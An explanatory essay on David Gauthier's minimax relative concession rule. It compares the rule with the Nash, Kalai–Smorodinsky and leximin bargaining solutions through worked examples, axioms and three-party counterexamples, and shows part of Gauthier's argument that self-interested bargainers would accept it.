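# Minimax relative concession: would rational contractors accept it?

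## What problem is the rule meant to solve?

Minimax relative concession is a rule for dividing the gains people make by cooperating. Bargainers compare the share of their possible gain that each would give up under each outcome, and choose the outcome where the largest such share is as small as possible. In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) argued that rational bargainers who care only about their own interests would accept this rule, and that the resulting division would also be fair. The rule belongs partly to bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, and partly to contractarianism, the view in moral philosophy that moral rules get their force from agreement among the people who live under them.

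### Why wanting a deal does not settle its terms

In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, Gauthier (1979) described several factories that discharge their waste into the same air. Each factory saves money this way whatever the others do, but the pollution costs them more in total than cleaner disposal would, so the owners would do better to agree to stop. They would not all gain equally, since the smoke may harm one factory badly and another hardly at all. A workable agreement therefore needs payments from those who gain most to those who would otherwise lose.

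Suppose that clean disposal by two factories would leave the first factory's owner $130,000 a year better off and the second's $30,000 worse off. Both owners gain if the first pays the second any amount between $30,000 and $130,000. A payment of $40,000 leaves the first owner with a gain of $90,000 and the second with $10,000, and a payment of $120,000 reverses these gains. The first owner can therefore truthfully say that the second would be foolish to turn down $40,000, and the second can just as truthfully say that the first would be foolish to refuse to pay $120,000.

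In bargaining theory, the baseline is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, which here is the result when both factories keep polluting. The feasible set contains every combination of results that the parties could reach together, including wasteful ones. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no party can gain without another losing. The cooperative surplus is what the parties gain together over the baseline, $100,000 in this example. Russell Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, describes it as the benefit of cooperation beyond what people might have produced separately.

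Rational parties will not accept less than their baseline, and they have no reason to leave part of the surplus unclaimed. These two conditions rule out many outcomes, but every payment between $30,000 and $130,000 satisfies both. Telling each owner to choose what is best for himself does not settle the payment either, because the owners' best outcomes lie at opposite ends of that range.

Sometimes even the baseline is in dispute. The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite imagined two musicians, Luke and Matthew, who live on either side of a thin wall and are free to practice only during the same hour each day (retold in Uzan-Milofsky 2006, *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*). Each man would most like to play alone. If they cannot agree, Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather have both of them play at once than have silence, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Matthew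 can therefore threaten to play regardless, which would hurt him less than it would hurt Luke. If the baseline reflects these threats, the Nash solution (the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the baseline) gives Matthew nine evenings for every one of Luke's. Braithwaite found that too lopsided, and his own formula gave Matthew 27 evenings to Luke's 16.

Two careful theorists divided the evenings very differently in the same quarrel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* names five leading solutions to the bargaining problem, including Gauthier's, and cites critics who think the problem has no determinate answer unless the theorist adds unrealistic or controversial assumptions. Anyone who claims that rational people would settle on one rule has to explain what is wrong with the others.

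### Measuring what each party gains

Money served as the measure for the factories, but it does not work in general. The same sum may matter little to one owner and a great deal to another who is close to bankruptcy, and many bargains, such as the one over practice time, involve no money. Bargaining theorists instead use utility, in a sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, made precise. Utility in this sense is a number that represents a person's preferences, not a quantity of pleasure, and theorists derive it from that person's choices between gambles.

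Luke prefers playing alone to silence, and silence to both men playing at once. If we give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, we can find the utility of silence by offering him a choice between silence for certain and a gamble in which he plays alone with probability *p* and both men play with probability 1 − *p*. He takes the gamble when *p* is close to 1 and silence when *p* is close to 0. At some value in between, he is indifferent. If that value is 0.4, silence has a utility of 0.4 for him. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices meet a few consistency conditions (for example, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), numbers of this kind exist for all the outcomes, and the person always chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility.

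The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. If we used 20 and 100 instead, silence would get 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, and the new numbers would describe the same preferences. A theorist may replace every utility *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, compares this to temperature, where the zero point and the size of a degree are also set by convention.

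We therefore cannot compare one person's raw utilities with another's. If some division of the evenings has a utility of 0.4 for Luke and 0.6 for Matthew, we cannot conclude that Matthew does better out of it. Some natural-looking rules fail for this reason. "Choose the outcome with the largest total utility" would favor Matthew far more if we multiplied all his numbers by ten, although nobody's preferences had changed. "Give both the same gain in utility" has the same defect.

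Proportions within one person's scale do survive the change. Silence lies 40 per cent of the way from Luke's worst outcome to his best on either scale, since (52 − 20) / (100 − 20) is also 0.4. Gauthier built his rule on this fact. He placed each party's result, measured on that party's own scale, within the range from its baseline to its maximal claim (the most the party could get from cooperation while no other party falls below its baseline), and he compared only the proportions. The mathematics of utility does not settle whether equal proportions deserve the moral weight he gave them.

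### Gauthier's project

Gauthier wanted to use bargaining theory to derive morality, or at least the part of it that concerns the fair distribution of benefits, from the rational choice of people who need not care about one another. In *Right constraints*, Percy Lehning (1990) quotes the aim stated in Gauthier's book, which is to validate a conception of morality as "a set of rational, impartial constraints" on the pursuit of individual interest.

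The aim seems paradoxical, because preference would have to supply the reason for a check on itself. In an example from the 1979 essay, someone who takes the largest slice of cake acts on preference, and the person who objects that this is unfair wants fairness to hold preference in check. Gauthier rejected two easy solutions: that deep down people really prefer to be fair, and that reason requires each of us to count everyone's preferences as our own. He thought that either one puts morality into the premises, so the argument can no longer show that morality follows from something else.

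This explains why he describes the bargainers as indifferent to one another, though he did not think real people are. Margaret Moore points out that if moral rules further our interests, it is not hard to explain why we should obey them. Susan Dimock gives another reason for leaving affection out of the bargain, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* reports. People who care about others may accept worse terms because they care, and many cultures train women to do this. But the assumption also creates a problem, because real people do have ties to others and may see little reason to keep an agreement that suits only bargainers who have none.

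The bargain is also hypothetical. We are to judge an existing practice by asking whether rational people would have agreed to it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to theories of this kind that an agreement nobody made binds nobody. Most contractarians now reply that the imagined agreement is meant to reveal what reasons people have, not to bind them. That reply depends heavily on the account of what the bargainers would accept, because if rational people could just as well have accepted something else, the thought experiment has revealed no reason to follow this rule in particular.

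Gauthier thought people need no such rule in a perfectly competitive market, where no one's actions impose uncompensated costs on others, because each person's pursuit of gain already leads to an efficient result. He called such a market a "morally free zone". In his view, morality is needed where the market fails, as it does with the factories' smoke. For those cases, his theory needs a principle for dividing the surplus, a reason for people to comply once they have agreed, and a fair starting point for the bargain.

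Minimax relative concession addresses only the first of these tasks. An example in the 1983 lecture shows how much that leaves open. Ten people can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good, and every unit brings each of the ten a benefit of $1. If all pay, each ends up $5 ahead. But if *n* of the others pay, someone who also pays ends up with *n* − 4 dollars, and someone who does not pay ends up with *n*. Not paying is better by $4 whatever the others do, so ten people who each reason this way get nothing. The agreement falls apart even though the ten have no quarrel about the split, since everyone pays the same and would gain the same.

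Gauthier's solution to this second problem is constrained maximization, the disposition to keep fair and mutually advantageous agreements as long as one expects others to keep them, even when cheating would bring a greater benefit. He argued that people with this disposition can expect to do better than people who always maximize directly, if enough people have it and they can usually recognize one another, because they can cooperate with one another and exclude known cheats.

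For the starting point he proposed the Lockean proviso, which forbids bettering oneself by worsening another's position before the bargaining begins. The three parts depend on one another. A constrained maximizer complies only with fair terms, so she needs the rule to determine which terms are fair. A party robbed beforehand has little reason to honor a division of what remains, however even.

### Bargainers who know who they are

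Gauthier took the idea that justice belongs to the theory of rational choice from the philosopher John Rawls, but he used it differently. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, interests or place in society. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier used a similar device, in which the chooser has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone and so prefers the arrangement with the highest average utility. Rawls thought instead that people in such deep uncertainty would look first to the position of the worst off.

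Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and what they can do without the others. The 1983 lecture uses a story about a party to explain how their choice differs from one made behind a veil of ignorance. Jane wants to go only if Brian will be absent. If Brian's attendance depends on whether his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane faces a fixed but unknown fact and can weigh the odds. If Brian wants to go only when Jane does, each has to predict what the other will choose, knowing that the other is doing the same. Gauthier calls Jane's first problem parametric and her second strategic. He argues that the choice behind the veil is parametric, even though it looks strategic, because people who know nothing that sets them apart have nothing to bargain over, and one person's decision can stand for everyone's. Gauthier thought that this misses the purpose of morality, which is to govern dealings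 between people who know they differ.

Gauthier needs a bargaining rule because he keeps the differences between the contractors and so has to reconcile their conflicting rankings. Rawls and Harsanyi remove those differences, so they need only a theory of individual choice under uncertainty.

Rawls considered and rejected bargaining solutions. "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly a principle of fairness," he wrote in 1958, and Matthew's nine evenings in ten illustrate his worry. The political philosopher Brian Barry later pressed the same complaint against theories of justice as mutual advantage, in which, as Uzan-Milofsky recounts, justice is the least that self-interested people must concede to get others to cooperate. The veil avoids this problem, since nobody can exploit a strength they do not know they have. But a strong party that knows its strength can ask why it should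 be bound by what it would have chosen in ignorance. Gauthier wanted an answer that such a party could accept with full knowledge of its position, so he had to let that position partly influence the bargain.

An AI safety specification states mathematically which effects of an AI system are acceptable, and engineers verify the system against it. Designers of these specifications face a similar difficulty when the parties concerned disagree about those effects and differ in power. They are interested in minimax relative concession because it would pick out one compromise without comparing one party's utility with another's, and because, if Gauthier is right, even the strongest party would have reason to accept the rule.

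## How is the rule computed, and is it the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution?

For the two factory owners, minimax relative concession sets the payment at $80,000 if each owner's utility rises in proportion to money. Each could gain at most $100,000, the first by paying only the $30,000 that covers the second's loss, and the second by getting the first to pay $130,000. At $80,000, each gains $50,000 and so gives up half of their maximum gain. Any other payment would make one of them give up more than half.

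The answer changes if the second owner is close to bankruptcy, so that the first dollars matter to her far more than the last. Suppose her utility is the square root of her gain, counting $100,000 as 1. A gain of $38,200 then takes her about 62 per cent of the way from her baseline to her maximal claim, because the square root of 0.382 is 0.618. The remaining $61,800 also takes the first owner about 62 per cent of the way, so the rule sets the payment at $68,200. The owner who needs the money more gets less of it, because a small sum already satisfies a large share of her claim.

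### The formulas

The calculation takes three numbers for each party, all on that party's own utility scale: its baseline *d*, its maximal claim *m*, and the utility *x* that it gets from the outcome under consideration. These give two proportions:

- relative concession = (*m* − *x*) / (*m* − *d*)
- relative gain = (*x* − *d*) / (*m* − *d*)

A party that gets its whole claim has a relative concession of 0 and a relative gain of 1, and a party left at its baseline has the reverse. The two numbers add to 1. Neither changes if a theorist rewrites the party's utilities as *au* + *b*, since *b* disappears in the subtractions and *a* cancels in the division. The formulas are undefined for a party that cannot gain anything, because its maximal claim equals its baseline and the denominator is zero.

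If three parties concede 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, their relative gains are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, and the party with the largest concession also has the smallest relative gain. This holds for any set of numbers, so minimizing the largest concession also maximizes the smallest relative gain. Gauthier calls this second version "maximin relative benefit" and relies on it to argue that the rule is fair as well as rational.

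### A worked example

Suppose two parties can agree on any of four outcomes or on a lottery among them. The outcomes have utilities (0, 0), (10, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 5), with the first party's utility listed first. An even chance of (10, 0) and (6, 4) is worth (8, 2). On a graph, the feasible set is the four-sided area with the four outcomes as corners. The baseline is (0, 0).

The first party's maximal claim is 10 and the second's is 5. They cannot both have their claims, since (10, 5), which bargaining theorists call the ideal point, lies outside the feasible set. Both parties have the same relative gain at each point on the straight line from the baseline to the ideal point, and this gain grows toward the ideal point. The line leaves the feasible set on the edge between (6, 4) and (10, 0), where the two utilities add up to 10. Since the first party's utility on the line is always twice the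 second's, the crossing point is (6.67, 3.33), where each party concedes one third of its claim.

No other feasible outcome has a smaller largest relative concession. If the first party gets more than 6.67, the second gets less than 3.33 and concedes more than a third. If the second party gets more than 3.33, the first concedes more than a third.

| Rule | Outcome | First party concedes | Second party concedes |
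|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax relative concession | (6.67, 3.33) | 33% | 33% |
| Nash solution | (6, 4) | 40% | 20% |
| Equal absolute gains | (4.29, 4.29) | 57% | 14% |

The Nash solution is (6, 4) because the product of the gains there is 24, against 22.2 at (6.67, 3.33). Of the three rules, equal absolute gains is the least favorable to the first party, but that depends on the units. If we double all the second party's utilities, the corners become (0, 0), (10, 0), (6, 8) and (0, 10), and the largest equal gains are now 6.67 each, which is (6.67, 3.33) in the old units. The other two rules select the same outcomes as before, with the second party's utilities doubled.

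The result also depends on which outcomes count toward a maximal claim. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker 2020) describes the same calculation as finding the largest share β that every party can have of its greatest possible increase. But it takes each party's maximum over all feasible outcomes, including any that would leave someone else below the baseline. Suppose the parties in the example could also reach (12, −2). The second party would never agree to that, but including it in Chen and Hooker's formula raises the first party's maximum to 12 and moves the outcome to (7.06, 2.94). Under Gauthier's definition, the maximal claim stays at 10 and the outcome does not change.

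### Why two parties end up with equal concessions

The rule requires only that the largest concession be as small as possible, but with two parties this makes the concessions equal. Suppose that at some outcome the second party has a smaller relative gain than the first. The parties could replace this outcome with a lottery that gives it a high probability and the second party's best outcome a low one. The second party's relative gain then rises. The first party's may fall, but if the probability of the second party's best outcome is small enough, it still exceeds what the second party had before. The smallest relative gain has therefore risen, so the rule does not select the original outcome.

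For two parties, minimax relative concession always selects the best feasible outcome at which their relative gains are equal. Bargaining theorists call this outcome the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, after the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky.

### The theorem of 1975

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) that exactly one solution for two parties satisfies four axioms. A solution here is a method that selects one outcome for every combination of feasible set and baseline, and the axioms are conditions on its selections.

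1. Pareto efficiency. The solution always selects a Pareto-efficient outcome.
2. Symmetry. If the feasible set and the baseline look the same after the parties swap places, both get the same utility. The axiom leaves no room for differences in patience or bargaining skill that the utilities do not already reflect.
3. Scale invariance. If a theorist rewrites a party's utilities as *au* + *b*, the solution selects the same outcome as before, expressed in the new numbers.
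4. Individual monotonicity. Suppose the feasible set changes so that the first party's maximal claim stays the same, but for every utility the first party might get, the second can now get at least as much as before. The second party must not end up with less. The same holds with the parties reversed.

John Nash, who began this branch of bargaining theory in 1950, also used the first three axioms, but his solution violates the fourth. In the worked example, suppose that a technical improvement replaces the corner (6, 4) with (10, 3.5), so that the corners are now (0, 0), (10, 0), (10, 3.5) and (0, 5). Both maximal claims stay the same. For any positive amount the first party gets, the second can now get more than before. When the first party gets 6, for instance, the second's maximum rises from 4 to 4.1. Yet the Nash solution moves from (6, 4) to (10, 3.5), so the second party is worse off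 after the improvement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (6.67, 3.33) to (7.69, 3.85), so both parties gain.

The original example illustrates the short proof that only one solution satisfies all four axioms. Scale invariance lets us measure each party's utility as a share of its maximal claim. The corners become (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and the point with equal relative gains is (2/3, 2/3). A smaller feasible set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2/3, 2/3) and (0, 1). This set stays the same when the parties swap places, so by symmetry and Pareto efficiency the solution to it must be (2/3, 2/3). The original set contains the smaller one and has the same maximal claims, so by monotonicity neither party may get less than 2/3 from the original set. No feasible outcome gives one party more than 2/3 without giving the other less, so the solution must be (2/3, 2/3) there too.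 The same steps work for any two-party problem.

The theorem supports Gauthier's rule only as far as its axioms are convincing, and individual monotonicity is the one most open to doubt. In the example with the technical improvement, the Nash solution leaves the second party half a unit worse off and the first four units better off. Someone might think it reasonable for the second party to give up a little when doing so now helps the first so much. If it is reasonable, the second party's loss doesn't count against the Nash solution.

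Howard Raiffa had proposed the same solution for two parties in 1953, without the axioms. Roth (1979) writes in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* that Raiffa thought of it as a way for an impartial arbiter to settle a dispute, while Nash was trying to predict what rational players would agree on. Roth also credits H. W. Crott, who arrived at the solution in 1971 from experimental results, and mentions a Russian paper that attributes it to the game theorist Germeier. Gauthier is closer to Nash than to Raiffa, because he claims that rational bargainers would accept the rule with no arbiter to impose it.

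### Options that nobody would have chosen

Nash's fourth axiom was the independence of irrelevant alternatives, not monotonicity. If a solution selects an outcome and some other outcomes then become unavailable, the axiom requires the solution to select the same outcome again.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not satisfy this axiom. In the four-corner example, deleting every outcome that gives the first party more than 8 lowers that party's maximal claim to 8 and moves the ideal point to (8, 5). The line of equal relative gains now crosses the same edge at (6.15, 3.85), where each party concedes 23 per cent of its claim. The old choice of (6.67, 3.33) is still available, but the first party would now concede only a sixth of its claim there, while the second would concede a third. The Nash solution stays at (6, 4).

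The first party loses half a unit because of outcomes that neither side expected to agree on, which may seem odd. Counting those outcomes also gives the second party a motive to have them ruled out before bargaining starts.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa thought in 1957 that outcomes of this kind should matter. *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen, 2016) illustrates their view with two parties who can divide one unit of utility however they like. The natural agreement is half each. Now suppose that the second party can get at most one half. Under Nash's axiom the agreement stays the same, so the second party gets its maximum and the first gets only half of its own. Luce and Raiffa thought that the second party would plausibly settle for less, because what people can hope for affects how they negotiate. The Kalai–Smorodinsky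 solution gives the first party two thirds and the second one third.

The choice between the axioms depends partly on how one understands maximal claims. If, as Driesen assumes, they shape what bargainers demand and will accept, then removing the outcomes that determine those claims changes the bargain. Nash's axiom looks more reasonable if bargainers care only about outcomes they could realistically agree on. Gauthier needs the first view, and must show that rational people would take it, not merely that people do.

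Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* starts from three conditions that the two solutions share: symmetry, scale invariance, and a weak form of efficiency under which no other outcome is better for both parties. Among solutions that meet these conditions, only Nash's is independent of irrelevant alternatives and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's is monotonic, so none has both properties.

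The two solutions are still closely related. Rachmilevitch describes a family of solutions, due to Sobel, that maximize an average of the parties' relative gains, computed by raising each gain to a power *a*, averaging the results, and then undoing the power. With *a* = 1, the solution maximizes the sum of relative gains. As *a* approaches 0, it becomes the Nash solution. As *a* falls toward minus infinity, the smaller relative gain gets more weight, until it is all that counts and the result is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Bargainers who disagree about whether to use Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky are therefore disagreeing about how much extra weight to give the party with the smaller relative gain. Both solutions guarantee each party at least half of its greatest possible gain.

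### Where the rules part with three parties

The match between Gauthier's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution holds for two parties but does not extend to more, and a social contract has more than two. Suppose two tenants want the same room on the same day, and the landlord receives the same rent whichever of them has it. Listing the tenants first and the landlord last, the utilities are (1, 0, 1) if the first tenant has the room, (0, 1, 1) if the second has it, and (0, 0, 0) if it stays empty. The parties can also choose any lottery over these outcomes. Each party's maximal claim is 1.

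If the first tenant gets the room with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the landlord receives rent with probability *p* + *q*. The three relative gains are equal only if *p*, *q* and *p* + *q* are all 0. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, applied strictly, therefore leaves the room empty. Minimax relative concession picks an even lottery between the tenants, with utilities (1/2, 1/2, 1). Each tenant concedes half, which is the least the worse-off tenant can concede, and the landlord concedes nothing.

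The lottery argument that two parties must have equal relative gains does not work here. With two parties, a lottery that mixed in the best outcome for the party with the smaller relative gain raised that party's gain at the expense of the other, who had gain to spare. At (1/2, 1/2, 1) the landlord has gain to spare, but taking it away helps neither tenant. A lottery that helps the first tenant takes from the second, whose relative gain is no larger than the first's.

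Gauthier's wording fits the minimax version. In *Morals by Agreement*, the parties to a bargain first ask for the most they could get, and each then makes a concession "no greater in relative magnitude than the minimax concession" (quoted in *Bargaining, Justice, and Justification*, 1988). This wording allows the landlord to concede less than the tenants. Braybrooke's *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (1982), which predates *Morals by Agreement*, describes the principle as a demand for the largest equal relative advantage because this is easier to talk about. It adds that the description holds only on certain assumptions, and that there are more of these than Gauthier originally thought. The tenants' case shows why such assumptions are necessary.

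The minimax version also guarantees each of *n* parties a relative gain of at least 1/*n*. The parties could draw lots to decide whose best outcome they will all adopt. Each would have a 1/*n* chance of its full claim and would otherwise get at least its baseline, so everyone's relative gain would be at least 1/*n*. Minimax relative concession makes the smallest relative gain as large as possible, so it can never leave anyone with less than that. The strict version lacks this guarantee, and in the tenants' case it leaves all three parties with nothing.

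The difference looks smaller if the parties can throw utility away, as many bargaining models assume. The landlord could burn half the rent, which makes (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) feasible and gives the strict version a better outcome than an empty room. But minimax relative concession then no longer picks one point, because the largest concession is one half at (1/2, 1/2, 1), at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) and at every outcome in between. Some of these tied outcomes waste the landlord's money without benefiting anyone.

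Ties of this kind do not depend on throwing utility away. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives a case in which any one of three parties can get 1 while the others get nothing, or all three can agree on (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) or (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The strict version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), although the third party could have more without the others getting less. Minimax relative concession ranks the two agreements equally, since the largest concession is 0.4 in both.

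### Why the theorem does not carry over

Roth proved in 1979 that, for three or more parties, no solution combines Pareto efficiency and symmetry with a condition slightly weaker than individual monotonicity. This condition requires that no party end up with less when the feasible set grows while the baseline and all maximal claims stay the same.

Roth's proof starts with the same feasible set as the tenants' case, where any efficient agreement fills the room and so gives the landlord 1. The proof then enlarges the set to include every outcome in which no party gets more than 1 and the three utilities add up to at most 2. The parties could now reach (1, 1, 0), with both tenants sharing the room rent-free. The maximal claims are still 1 each. The larger set treats all three parties alike, so an efficient and symmetric solution must give each of them 2/3. The landlord's utility therefore falls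 from 1 to 2/3 although the feasible set only grew, which violates monotonicity.

*The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (2015) shows that dropping symmetry does not help either. Roth's example suggests why. In the larger set, the three utilities add up to at most 2, so every solution must give at least one party less than 1. We can put that party in the landlord's position in the smaller set, where efficiency gives it 1, so it loses when the set grows.

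Anyone who wants efficiency for a larger group therefore has to weaken monotonicity. The landlord's case makes this easier to accept. He received the full rent because the tenants had no use for the room that bypassed him, and once they have a use for it, it is not obvious that he should be immune from loss. But Gauthier cannot base an agreement among many people on Kalai and Smorodinsky's theorem, because the axioms that single out their solution for two parties contradict one another for three.

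### Leximin

The usual fix is leximin, which starts, like minimax relative concession, by making the smallest relative gain as large as possible. If several outcomes tie, it keeps those with the largest second-smallest gain, then those with the largest third-smallest, and so on. When the tenants' landlord can burn rent, the first two steps give each tenant 1/2 and the third gives the landlord 1. In Goel and Krishnaswamy's case, leximin selects (0.6, 0.6, 0.7).

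Requiring Pareto efficiency would also have settled these two cases, but it is not enough in general. Suppose two tenants must split a total relative gain of 1, while two other people independently split a total of 1.5, and nobody can have more than 1. The tenants get 0.5 each. The other two could take 1 and 0.5, or 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.75 each. All these outcomes are efficient, and the largest concession in each is 0.5. Only leximin selects 0.75 each.

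The first step in computing leximin is to find the largest relative gain that everyone can have at once, allowing some parties to have more. The next is to identify the parties who cannot go above that level without pushing someone else below it, and fix their gains there. There is always at least one such party, because if every party could rise above the level in some outcome that kept the others at or above it, an even lottery over those outcomes would lift all of them above it at once. These steps repeat for the remaining parties until everyone's gain is fixed. Goel and Krishnaswamy note that the result is always unique and Pareto-efficient, and that for two parties it matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

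Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, gave leximin its own set of axioms. He kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, and weakened the two conditions on which Nash differed from Kalai and Smorodinsky. Deleting unchosen outcomes must leave the choice unchanged only if the ideal point also stays the same. Monotonicity, in Driesen's statement, protects a party only when the set grows but the combinations of utility open to all the other parties stay the same. It does not protect the landlord here, because the larger set allows both tenants to have 1 and the smaller one does not. Leximin is the only solution that satisfies all five axioms.

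Imai also notes that a suitably adapted version of his result would support Rawls's principle of looking first to the worst off. The resemblance is partly formal, because the two rules differ on who is worst off. Rawls's worst-off group has the least in absolute terms, while leximin over relative gains puts first the party with the smallest share of its possible gain. It gives priority to someone who gets 40 out of a possible 100 over someone who gets 5 out of a possible 10, even if both gains are measured in the same currency.

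Leximin is the natural way to complete Gauthier's rule so that it selects one outcome for any number of people. It keeps his central idea, because it never increases the largest concession. But his argument for the rule would also have to justify the added judgment that, once the largest concession is as small as possible, reducing the second largest matters more than any total benefit to the others.

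### A compromise between equal gains and equal losses

Another defense of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from two common ideas of fairness, equal gains over the baseline and equal losses relative to the parties' maximal claims. In the four-corner example, equal gains give (4.29, 4.29) and equal losses give (7.5, 2.5), which leaves each party 2.5 below its claim. Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, calls a solution minimally equitable if every party always gets at least the smaller of the two amounts these ideas would give it. Here that means at least 4.29 for the first party and 2.5 for the second.

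Rachmilevitch proved that for two parties the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-invariant solution with this guarantee. The Nash outcome of (6, 4) meets the standard in the original units, but not when each party's utility is measured as a share of its maximal claim. Both ideas of fairness then recommend (2/3, 2/3), so no other outcome meets the standard, and the Nash solution gives the first party only 0.6. This is a good argument for anyone who finds both ideas appealing and does not want the answer to depend on units, but a strong party with no interest in fairness could ignore it.

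For three or more parties, Rachmilevitch states that no scale-invariant solution guarantees minimal equity. His proof depends on an example, which he omits, where the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution falls short. No such example can exist where an equal-loss outcome is feasible. Suppose everyone gains *e* at the equal-gain outcome and loses *l* at the equal-loss outcome. A lottery that selects the equal-loss outcome with probability *e*/(*e* + *l*), and the equal-gain outcome otherwise, gives every party a relative gain of *e*/(*e* + *l*). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone at least that much. A party whose maximal claim is *e* + *l* or more therefore gains at least *e*, and a party with a smaller claim loses less than *l*.

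With three parties, the equal-loss outcome may not exist. Suppose the maximal claims are 10, 10 and 1, and the parties can only draw lots, with any probabilities, for whose claim to satisfy in full while the others get nothing. The third party cannot lose more than 1 without falling below its baseline, so equal losses would require the first two to get at least 9 each. Each would then need at least a 90 per cent chance of winning the same draw, which is impossible because only one party can win.

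## Why would self-interested bargainers agree to it?

Gauthier argues for minimax relative concession by describing how rational people would bargain and trying to show that they would accept the rule, however many there are. His argument does not use Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms. He gives a short version in his 1979 essay and the full one in chapter V of *Morals by Agreement*.

### Claims, then concessions

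The bargaining has two stages. Each party first claims the most it could get from cooperation. The claims usually add up to more than the parties can produce, so in the second stage they offer to take less until they reach a feasible outcome. In the four-corner example, the first party claims 10 and the second claims 5. They cannot both have their claims, so at least one has to give something up.

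Gauthier makes strong assumptions about the bargainers. According to Uzan-Milofsky, each party wants the gains from cooperation, assumes that the others are equally rational, and knows everyone's true utilities, so bluffing is useless. Gauthier thinks threats are useless too, because carrying one out would be irrational and the others know this. Without threats, the quarrel over the practice hour ends in a much more even split. Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier's rule would let Matthew play on 56 per cent of the evenings, far fewer than the Nash solution gives him.

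A party may claim only surplus that it would help to produce. With two parties this limit makes no difference, because there is no surplus unless both take part, but with three it can matter a lot. Suppose Ann and Bea can earn $80,000 together, or $100,000 if Carl joins them, and that no one can earn anything alone or in any other pair. If Carl could claim the whole $100,000, as Ann and Bea can, the rule would give each of them a third, or about $33,300. Ann and Bea would do better without Carl, taking $40,000 each.

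If Carl claims only the $20,000 that he adds, everyone gets 5/11 of their claim. That is about $45,500 each for Ann and Bea and $9,100 for Carl, so all three gain from working together. Gauthier defends the limit in the same way, arguing that if someone claims what the others could produce without him, they will prefer to exclude him, so a person who adds nothing can't claim anything.

### Why he compares proportions

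Gauthier's bargainers judge a concession by comparing it with what the others would give up. They cannot compare raw losses of utility, because each party's units are arbitrary. In the 1979 essay, Gauthier therefore gives each person a utility range, from total concession at the baseline to no concession at the maximal claim. Two people make equal concessions when they give up the same fraction of their ranges.

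*Morals by Agreement (Part 2)* (2010), a blog post on Gauthier's chapter, mentions two other ways to compare concessions. Harsanyi assumed that different people's utilities come in the same units, and the game theorist Ken Binmore suggested an index of how much a unit on one person's scale is worth on another's. A self-interested bargainer has a reason to dispute either proposal, because the choice of units affects how much she gets. Gauthier's fractions avoid this dispute, but this shows only that bargainers can compare the fractions. He still has to show that rational people would use them to settle their differences.

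### The four conditions

Gauthier lays down four conditions on rational bargaining, which Uzan-Milofsky restates from the book. In slightly plainer words, they are:

1. Claims. Each party claims as much of the surplus as it can, within the limit on what it helps to produce.
2. A possible agreement. Each party supposes that there is a feasible outcome that every rational party would be willing to accept.
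3. Willingness to concede. Each party is willing to make a concession if, in relative terms, it is no greater than the largest concession it supposes a rational party would make.
4. No needless concessions. No party concedes more than the second and third conditions require.

Gauthier takes the second condition to follow from the parties' desire to cooperate. If no outcome were acceptable to everyone, they would all stay at their baselines, although each could have had more. The fourth condition is ordinary self-interest.

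In the four-corner example, the largest concession at (6.67, 3.33) is one third, and every other outcome requires somebody to concede more. Each party supposes that some outcome is acceptable to all rational parties. Since every outcome requires somebody to concede at least a third, each party must suppose that some rational party would concede that much. By the third condition, each party is then willing to concede a third itself, which is enough for them to agree on (6.67, 3.33).

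Since the parties can agree on (6.67, 3.33), where each gives up a third of its claim, neither has a reason to concede more. The first party will reject (6, 4) because it would have to give up 40 per cent of its claim, and the second will reject (7, 3) for the same reason. This leaves (6.67, 3.33) as the only division both will accept.

The reasoning is the same for larger groups. Let *c* be the smallest possible value of the largest concession. Any agreement requires someone to concede at least *c*, so everyone is willing to concede up to *c*, and nobody will concede more. Some people may concede less. For example, when two tenants want the same room, *c* is one half and each tenant concedes that much, but the landlord concedes nothing because the agreement does not require him to.

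The conditions therefore describe both how the parties bargain and what they agree to. *Morals by Convention*, a thesis on Gauthier's project, quotes his description of the rule as governing "both the process and the content of rational agreement".

### Equal rationality

The argument depends most heavily on the third condition. Under this condition, a party who thinks some rational person would concede one third concludes that they should be willing to concede one third too. Gauthier justifies this step by saying that the parties are equally rational.

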